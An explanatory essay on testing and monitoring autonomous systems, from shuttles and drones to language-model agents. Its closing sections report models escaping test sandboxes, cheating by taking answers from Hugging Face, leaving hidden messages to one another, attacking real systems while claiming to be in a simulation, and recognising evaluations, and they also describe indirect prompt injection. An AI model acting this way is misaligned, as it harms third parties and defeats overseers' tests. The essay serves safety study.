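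Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar images, for example when these differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A monitor on the shuttle might reliably detect a camera that has come loose and points at the sky, yet miss a new type of mobility scooter.

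### Unsteady decisions as a warning

A monitor can also check the software's behavior instead of its inputs. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software kept changing how it classified the woman, and that alone might have served as a warning.

MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a doctoral dissertation from the university in Lugano, tested this idea on simulated drones that had to fly around obstacles. Three people looked at the path of each flight and decided by majority whether it was safe and whether it showed *decision uncertainty*, meaning hesitant or inconsistent movements. They labelled two sets of flights:

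| | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 64% | 89% |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |

Uncertainty and danger therefore often occurred together, but in 11% to 36% of the unsafe flights the drone showed no sign of uncertainty and flew steadily along a path too close to an obstacle. The same people judged safety and uncertainty from the same pictures, so one judgement may have influenced the other and made the link look stronger.

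The dissertation then describes an automatic monitor that uses only the drone's heading commands. A neural network learned to compress and reconstruct five-second stretches of these commands from flights far from any obstacle. It reconstructs ordinary patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. The monitor caught 52% of the unsafe flights in the first set, with the first alarm coming an average of 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. It caught 87% in the second set, with an average warning of 42 seconds. Both averages give a person enough time to step in.

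### Changes over months

Some changes are too gradual to show up on any single lap. A camera lens clouds, or a new housing estate brings more children past the school. Engineers call this *drift* and look for it in running totals.

Suppose the fallback takes control 20 times a week. The weekly count would vary by chance by four or five, about the square root of 20. If takeovers doubled to 40, control room staff would notice within a week. If they rose to 24, a single week would look normal. Over about 11 weeks, though, the expected total would be about 225, with a chance variation of 15, and the extra takeovers would add up to about 45, three times that variation. Staff would then have good reason to look for a cause, as Waymo's engineers did with the school buses.

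The comparison needs a fixed starting point. If takeovers grew by 2% a month and the staff compared each month only with the one before, they might never notice, although the monthly number would rise by 61% in two years. They also have to allow for the seasons, which is difficult in the first year, and for changes in what they record. Even a real rise doesn't show whether the town, the shuttle or the monitor has changed.

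Totals reveal drift only in frequent events. If a change in the town raised the risk of a fatal collision from one in a million laps to one in 100,000, the shuttle would probably run for years without any sign of it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 95% of dangerous novelties and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases. If one case in 10,000 is a dangerous novelty, the share of alarms that are real is

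0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0019,

or about one in 500. If the shuttle met 10,000 cases a day, about 200 per lap, it would raise ten false alarms on every lap.

Even if the detector caught every novelty, only one alarm in 501 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 10,500. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) warn in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms, which defeats its purpose.

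The drone monitor would probably also raise mostly false alarms if unsafe flights were rare. It raised alarms on about 10% of the safe flights in each set. In the second set, 74% of its alarms were on unsafe flights, but a quarter of the flights in that set were unsafe because a search program had generated difficult tests. If only one flight in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The false-alarm rate might be lower on easy flights, but the dissertation didn't measure those separately.

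One way to reduce the disruption from false alarms is to have the shuttle slow down instead of stopping. If it slowed to 10 km/h for ten metres at each alarm, ten false alarms would add about 20 seconds to a lap, plus a little for braking and speeding up again. Another way is to require two detectors to agree. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in only 0.25% of cases, and about one joint alarm in 29 would be real. But the pair would miss almost 10% of the novelties instead of 5%.

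Simple physical limits largely avoid the problem. The braking monitor compares a measured distance with 14.8 metres instead of estimating how strange a scene is, so an alarm nearly always means that something solid is in the way. It will still stop the shuttle for a cardboard box, but it doesn't depend on anyone having imagined the object.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor that uses the same information as the main software may fail along with it. Torfah and colleagues studied a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by using a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre of the runway. They advise against giving the monitor the same images or the network's output, so their monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. After 500 simulated runs, it had learned to hand control to a safe controller mainly on clear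 afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow confused the network.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often drifted off the runway at one spot, where long black skid marks covered the centre line. The monitor failed there because its data did not include skid marks, just as the shuttle's test list did not include mirrors. Once the researchers added skid marks to the data, the monitor learned to switch there too, and the aircraft returned to the centre line. They discovered the gap only because the simulator happened to include the marks.

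Independent sensors make a shared failure less likely, though different hardware doesn't guarantee independence. If two monitors each miss 5% of dangers and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 0.25% of dangers. But if 2% of all dangers are invisible to both, they will both miss at least 2%, however good they are otherwise.

The mirror in the market square is a danger of this sort. Held at an angle, it deflects the lidar's laser pulses as well as visible light, so the lidar may also show an empty road. The radar may also miss the mirror, because its metal coating deflects radio waves too. But two people are carrying the mirror, and the lidar can detect people. If either of them is in the shuttle's lane and at least 14.8 metres away, the braking monitor will stop the shuttle without having to recognise the mirror. It won't stop the shuttle if both are standing just outside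 the lane.

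## Designing systems that tolerate unforeseen failure

Suppose the two people stand on either side of the shuttle's lane with the mirror between them, and the shuttle drives into it. The test list, the operating domain and the braking monitor have failed to prevent the collision. The harm still depends on the shuttle's speed, how soft its front is, whether it stops on contact, and whether its wheels can reach somebody who has fallen. Engineers can address all of these factors without anticipating the mirror.

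At 10 km/h the shuttle has less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 25 km/h, whatever went wrong beforehand. The engineers therefore don't need to predict the particular failure, which matters because nobody could list every possible cause. They do need to know which harms to limit, but there are fairly few: the shuttle can hit people, run over or trap them, throw its passengers about, catch fire, or block the way.

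### Four groups of safety principles

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of choosing fireproof materials over flammable ones that have to be kept cool. The shuttle's builders could choose a motor that cannot drive it faster than 25 km/h on flat ground, even if the software fails. They could extend the bodywork almost to the road to make it hard for anyone to end up under the wheels. The town could also move the route away from the ambulance entrance.

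*Safety reserves* make a system stronger than it should need to be. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load its engineers expect. According to Hansson, such factors allow for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, as well as imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the loads and materials, but they can hardly estimate the chance that their own calculation is wrong.

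The shuttle's braking monitor could have a reserve of this kind. If the engineers doubled the braking distance in its formula, the trigger distance at full speed would grow from 14.8 to 24.9 metres. The shuttle would then stop in time even if its brakes had only half the worst-case strength the engineers assumed, whether the cause was diesel on the road, worn pads or an arithmetic error. However, it would also brake for many more people who were about to step out of its way. Reserves can also shrink in use. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

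*Safe failure* means that a system ends up in a harmless state when it breaks down. Classic examples are a valve that lets steam out of an overheated boiler and a handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. On the shuttle, springs could apply the brakes unless electric power held them off. Any loss of power would then stop the shuttle, whether the cause was a flat battery, a cut cable or a fire.

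*Procedural safeguards* are things that people do, such as inspecting the brakes, training the control-room staff and reporting near misses. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* cites experience from air traffic control and nuclear power as evidence that incident reports are an efficient way to prevent accidents, and that anonymous reporting makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. These safeguards are probably the least dependable of the four, because they work only if people keep doing them.

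### Why the lifeboats stay

Hansson uses the *Titanic* to explain why it is worth paying for protection against failures that engineers consider extremely unlikely. The ship could float with four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded, so people believed that it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

Hansson then imagines a new ship that, according to a convincing analysis, is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they saved. He argues that a good engineer should still include them, because the analysis may be wrong.

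Suppose analysts calculate a one-in-a-million chance that a ship will sink, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance of sinking is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possible mistake. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would hardly change the total, whereas lifeboats help whether or not the analysts are wrong. This argument has a limit, because it could be used to justify any precaution. It is strongest for inexpensive measures that work against many causes of a disaster.

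### Reversible actions and limits on authority

When a machine makes its own decisions, engineers can also design it to give priority to reversible actions, and they can restrict what it is able to do.

When the shuttle's sensors disagree, it should wait, or creep forward so slowly that it can stop at the first touch. It can drive on after an unnecessary five-second wait at a crossing, but nobody can undo the damage if it drives over something. Its doors should likewise close gently and reopen when they meet resistance. Whether an action is reversible depends on the surroundings, however. The same five-second wait may matter when an ambulance is behind the shuttle.

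Limits on authority prevent the main software from carrying out certain commands. It might be unable to release the brakes after a collision, mount a kerb, or switch off the braking monitor. The limits apply whether a bad command comes from a bug, a hacker or a badly trained network. They also rule out some good decisions. A shuttle that can never mount a kerb can't make room for a fire engine in a narrow street, so engineers have to weigh the harm a limit prevents against the useful actions it rules out.

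### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers can also give the same job to more than one part, which they call *redundancy*. Suppose the shuttle has two separate channels that detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 uses.

Because either channel can stop the shuttle, a false alarm in either one causes a needless stop. Engineers can avoid this by using three channels and a majority vote, so that a single false alarm no longer stops the shuttle. The vote goes wrong only if at least two channels fail together, which happens about three times in a million (3 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

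Channels that share a power supply will sometimes fail together, like monitors that share a blind spot. The table shows the effect when a fraction of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables all the channels at once.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels all fail | Three channels all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
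| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, that cause removes 99% of the gain from the second channel and nearly all the gain from the third. To do better, engineers have to find and remove the common cause, because adding more channels won't help.

Copies of the same software share every fault. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for a US defence think tank, describes how the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighter jets all shut down as the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft.

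### Separate programmers, same mistakes

*N-version programming* is based on the idea that different teams may make different mistakes. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Airbus A310 used a version of this for its wing flaps, with two programs running side by side. If they disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures.

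*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any textbook but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

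Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) on the blog Shape of Code. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, each program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced student's program contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others,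 so different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already used and corrected in an earlier experiment.

They cautioned that the result came from versions of one short program, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience. It showed only that several versions together are less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, and they could still be more reliable than a single version.

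In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions, where many programs computed the wrong circle around three points.

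Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and almost any two others could outvote it. Voting did little against mistakes that the programs shared. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases.

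The shuttle's engineers can expect something similar if they hire two teams to write the braking monitor from one specification. If the specification doesn't mention mirrors, the shuttle will probably drive into one with either program. The engineers are likely to gain more from a channel that works on a different principle, such as a strip along the bumper that cuts the motor and applies the brakes when it touches anything. The strip acts too late to prevent a collision, but it doesn't need to detect the mirror in advance.

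Even then, engineers can't easily check that the two channels are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability aircraft need. By the 3/p rule, confirming even a rate of one joint failure in a million uses would take about three million uses.

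### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A fallback usually ends in some action, even if only stopping, and in an open environment that action can be wrong. The most serious example so far is the crash that preceded the end of Cruise's robotaxi service.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. According to an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) gave to California's regulator, the driverless car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and stopped less than two seconds later. It would have done her no further harm if it had stayed there.

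Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over out of traffic after a less severe one, such as a side impact. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, so the software took the collision for a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but it did not detect this because of an error in its map. It set off again within a tenth of a second and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

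Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time, but the software didn't identify them as a person's. The manoeuvre ended when a check on the wheels detected that they were no longer turning together, because her body was resisting the car's motion. The check wasn't designed to detect people. Koopman (2024), drawing on the investigation reports, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

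The car industry calls the intended end state of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the official definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest action. He thinks the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. Staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the woman.

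Cruise had a reason to move its cars out of the way, because stranded robotaxis had blocked San Francisco streets earlier that year and drawn heavy criticism. After the crash, it recalled 950 vehicles. According to an NHTSA recall document, the software could also pull over after other collisions when it should have stayed still, so the whole fleet had the same fault.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

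Stopping can also be the wrong response. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve round them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned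 them to their depots in waves. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since changed the software so that cars receive information about outages and cross dark junctions more decisively.

Having people answer cars' questions is a sensible precaution, but it can fail suddenly if many cars need help at once. Suppose three people answer questions for 100 cars. Each car normally asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the work takes 50 of the 180 staff minutes available. If a power cut makes every car ask ten questions an hour, the work takes 500 minutes. After one hour the staff are 320 minutes behind, and the next car to ask will wait about an hour and three-quarters. Three people are plenty only if the cars need help at different times. The power cut was a common cause that made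 them all need help together, which overloaded the backup they shared.

Cruise's car moved without waiting for a person, while some of Waymo's waited too long for one, so neither rule is always safe. But a moving car can injure somebody in a second, whereas a stationary one usually does harm over minutes, which gives people time to respond. That is a good reason to make the shuttle stay put after any contact until somebody has looked around and under it. It could also have a release handle that lets paramedics push it out of the way if the control room doesn't answer.

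### How much damage before people regain control

Scharre applies similar reasoning to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He assumes such a weapon works properly under most conditions and asks what happens when it doesn't. Better testing can make failures rarer, but he regards them as inevitable in complex systems given enough time. He therefore focuses on a weapon's *damage potential*, the harm it could do before people can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to step in.

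Suppose a drone carries 12 missiles, fires one every two minutes, and starts to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. If its operators need ten minutes to notice and stop it, it makes five wrong attacks. If they have lost contact, it can make all 12. Forty such drones with the same fault could make 200 wrong attacks in ten minutes. Scharre calls this risk mass fratricide. A person who had to approve each attack might still approve the first wrong one, but could refuse the next after seeing the result. Scharre therefore values people more for keeping a mistake from being repeated than for preventing the first one.

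People, however, are often poor fail-safes. In Tempe, the operator of Uber's car was looking at her phone, and in Austin a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. Scharre himself describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots correctly identified the problem within 11 seconds. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board.

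Scharre concedes part of the objection, calling it "merely the illusion of control" to expect an inattentive person to grab the wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic. He thinks a brake pedal does add protection when the car moves slowly and an attentive person supervises it. Cummings (2026), a former US Navy pilot who studies autonomous systems, goes further in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*. She argues that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully, so countries that want them must test them much better, with real equipment as well as in simulation. But even much better testing cannot cover every situation these weapons would meet.

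Some limits on potential damage work without anyone having to react. A drone with two missiles, for example, can make at most two wrong attacks. But a military may be unwilling to adopt such limits if it expects its enemy not to. Scharre leaves that choice to the armed forces, which he says should weigh the risk against the military disadvantage of keeping a person in control.

The town has an easier choice, because nobody is competing with its shuttle. The control-room staff can help with harm that builds up over minutes, such as a blocked street, if there are enough of them to handle several problems at once. For harm that happens within a second or two, the engineers have to rely on the shuttle's low speed, soft front and brakes.

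## Language models and AI agents as a hard case

The shuttle can steer, brake, open its doors and do little else, so its engineers could list the harms it might cause and limit each one. Suppose the town also uses an AI agent, a language model connected to tools, in the control room. The agent reads email from passengers, the hospital and suppliers, changes the timetable, orders spare parts, searches the web, and writes and runs small programs. Its input can be any text that somebody sends or that it finds, and it can do anything its tools allow. It could pay a forged invoice, publish patients' names or cancel the service on the wrong day, and each new tool adds more possible harms.

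The counting argument also applies to language models, which read text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token messages, and the number of possible sequences of agent steps multiplies like the b^T courses of events on a street. Most of those messages are gibberish and many of the others mean the same thing, so testers can again let one case stand for many. But text is harder to sort into groups than weather, because "cancel my booking" and "cancel every booking" differ by one word yet require different actions.

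Text can also contain instructions. A mirror carried across the market square might fool the shuttle by accident, but somebody might deliberately send the agent an email telling it to forward the passenger list. Researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, and it works when a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read.

### Eight assumptions about the system under test

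Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, looked at agents that would, for example, keep a shared map of ships up to date or propose which units to move. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, and they argue that agents weaken all of them. The control-room agent could break each one:

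| What testers assume | How the town's agent could break it |
| --- | --- |
| Cases fall into groups that the system treats alike | Two similar requests lead it to use different tools and files |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which web pages to read |
| The connected tools and services stay the same | Staff connect it to the hospital's booking system after the tests |
| Repeated runs are independent trials of a stable process | An odd choice at an early step affects every later step |
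| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | It keeps notes that alter its behaviour, while its version number stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | It takes "keep passengers informed" as a reason to email everyone hourly |
| Tested parts predict how the whole will behave | It hands work to a second agent in free text that no test included |
| A person can follow the system and step in | It proposes hundreds of actions an hour for one person to approve |

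Unlike the shuttle's software, an agent with a memory changes without anyone updating it. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent passes its picture of the sea from one watch officer to the next and mixes its own inferences with the observations. The next officer can't tell them apart, and nothing prompts anyone to test the system again.

Test results for individual parts also may not hold when the parts are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together to obtain unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model on its own complied with less than 3% of the attacker's requests. They also point out that combinatorial testing assumes failures need only a few factors at once, and that nobody has validated this assumption for agents.

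Their main worry is about the *assurance case*, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. A developer can state clear claims and run every required test, and the argument that connects the tests to real use can still be missing. They therefore give up on broad claims such as "the agent is safe to use" and propose ten narrower ones. For the town's agent, four of these might be:

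- It is fit for answering timetable questions and changing bookings, and the town uses it for nothing else.
- Reviewers can recognise an unsafe series of steps even when the final answer looks right.
- Separate software blocks any payment above a set amount until a person approves it.
- Testers have repeated the same tasks many times and know how much the results vary.

These claims are easier to support, though Richard and colleagues say that many of the methods needed to do so are immature. Their analysis relies on public documents, not experiments, so it may miss better methods that armed forces keep secret. The paper leaves the question of how to show that human supervision works for later research.

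### Right once and right every time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly and get the same question wrong a minute later. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign (Google, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

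If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions and their variants, repetition would not lower its score. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, the model would pass five attempts in a row about 86% of the time (0.97^5). The drop that Kelly and colleagues found means that a substantial share of the errors are intermittent, so one pass is weak evidence about the next attempt.

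The scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. An agent that handles only text might therefore do better.

Small error rates matter more when an agent works in many steps. If each of 20 steps independently had a 97% chance of going right, about 54% of tasks would finish without a mistake. The true figure could be higher, since agents can notice and correct some of their own errors, or lower, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

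### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Popular language models receive billions of queries a day, but a typical safety test uses a few thousand at most. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 harmless answers show only that the model responds harmfully to fewer than about one query in 333. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn more from the same 1,000 queries by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure.

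Their measure is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries in real use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p. Testers can send the query many times and count the harmful answers, or read the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's calculations.
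3. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one query in a million.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, in which

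ln(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b,

where a is negative. The highest expected score then rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten:

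| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast is that a million queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts. Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 queries each had a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there would be a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

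Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query elicits the information) among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

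They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage shrank in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

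These results are good for a forecast of events nobody has yet seen, but they don't reach the scale of real use. The largest test covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. The line also depends on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can change its slope.

The method requires test queries and real queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries often represent future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. If somebody invents a new way to trick the town's agent, the tail of last month's email won't include it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its files, memory and what it finds on the web, but Jones and colleagues tested single answers rather than long tasks.

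### Telling a test from the real thing

A test can differ from real use because the model recognises it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

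Suppose the town runs 3,000 tests of its agent without a failure, and the agent recognises 96% of them as tests. In the worst case, it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so those 2,880 runs show nothing about its behaviour in use. The other 120 runs show only that it fails less than once in 40 uses, whereas the full 3,000 would have shown that it fails less than once in 1,000 if it had recognised none of them.

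The true loss of evidence may be much smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not clearly separating such thoughts from changes in behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic's measure linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company reported almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

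The town needs to know how much the agent's failure rate differs between tests and use. If the agent suspected a test just as often when it answered real passengers, and behaved accordingly, its test results would still apply. Anthropic similarly asks, in its published principles, that its models behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested.

Testers can also make the tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use a model. Checking whether the imitation is good enough remains a problem, because a model may detect clues that the testers overlooked.

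### When the test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been measuring how well their models could attack software, and for those tests had turned off the safeguards that block such attacks in their products.

OpenAI (2026) placed its models in an isolated environment whose only network access was through a server for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database.

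OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident, and some may have had no known solution. The agents rarely gave up, and they had found an unintended way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198.

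Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so it would have accepted the answers they already had.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue, because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about how the environment was set up. The three models involved reacted differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

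- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
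- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic regards these cases as closer to a failure of its test set-up than of the models' alignment, but adds that Mythos 5 fell short of how it should behave. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. The six runs therefore show that testers can be wrong about the conditions of their own test, but not how often a released model would do such things. OpenAI's environment had an unlisted way out, and Anthropic's was open when everyone thought it was closed.

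The runs are also a reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model's reasoning says that nobody real can get hurt. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 found reasons to continue when the targets were real. In a separate incident at AISI in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

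*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies, and recommends that testers count such behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

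A good result in one test is also weak evidence of a good result in another. When AISI measured how often models would continue an act of sabotage already under way, Opus 4.7 never did, while an early version of Mythos did so 7% of the time. Yet Opus 4.7 was the model that kept attacking the real company. Sabotage and hacking are different tasks, and AISI advised caution about its results because the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

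### Evidence that engineers can replay

Reducing uncertainty is in some ways easier for an agent than for the shuttle. Nobody can repeat a shuttle lap with the same child, sunlight and parked cars, but engineers can record everything an agent receives, including each model answer and tool reply. They can then rerun the task from the record, changing one thing at a time. If the town's agent cancels a service for no good reason, they can delete one note from its memory and rerun the task to see whether it still cancels.

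Complete records also let engineers look for a problem they didn't know about when it happened. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a later, larger scan, Anthropic used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. By then the company counted four incidents, and the scan found no others as severe.

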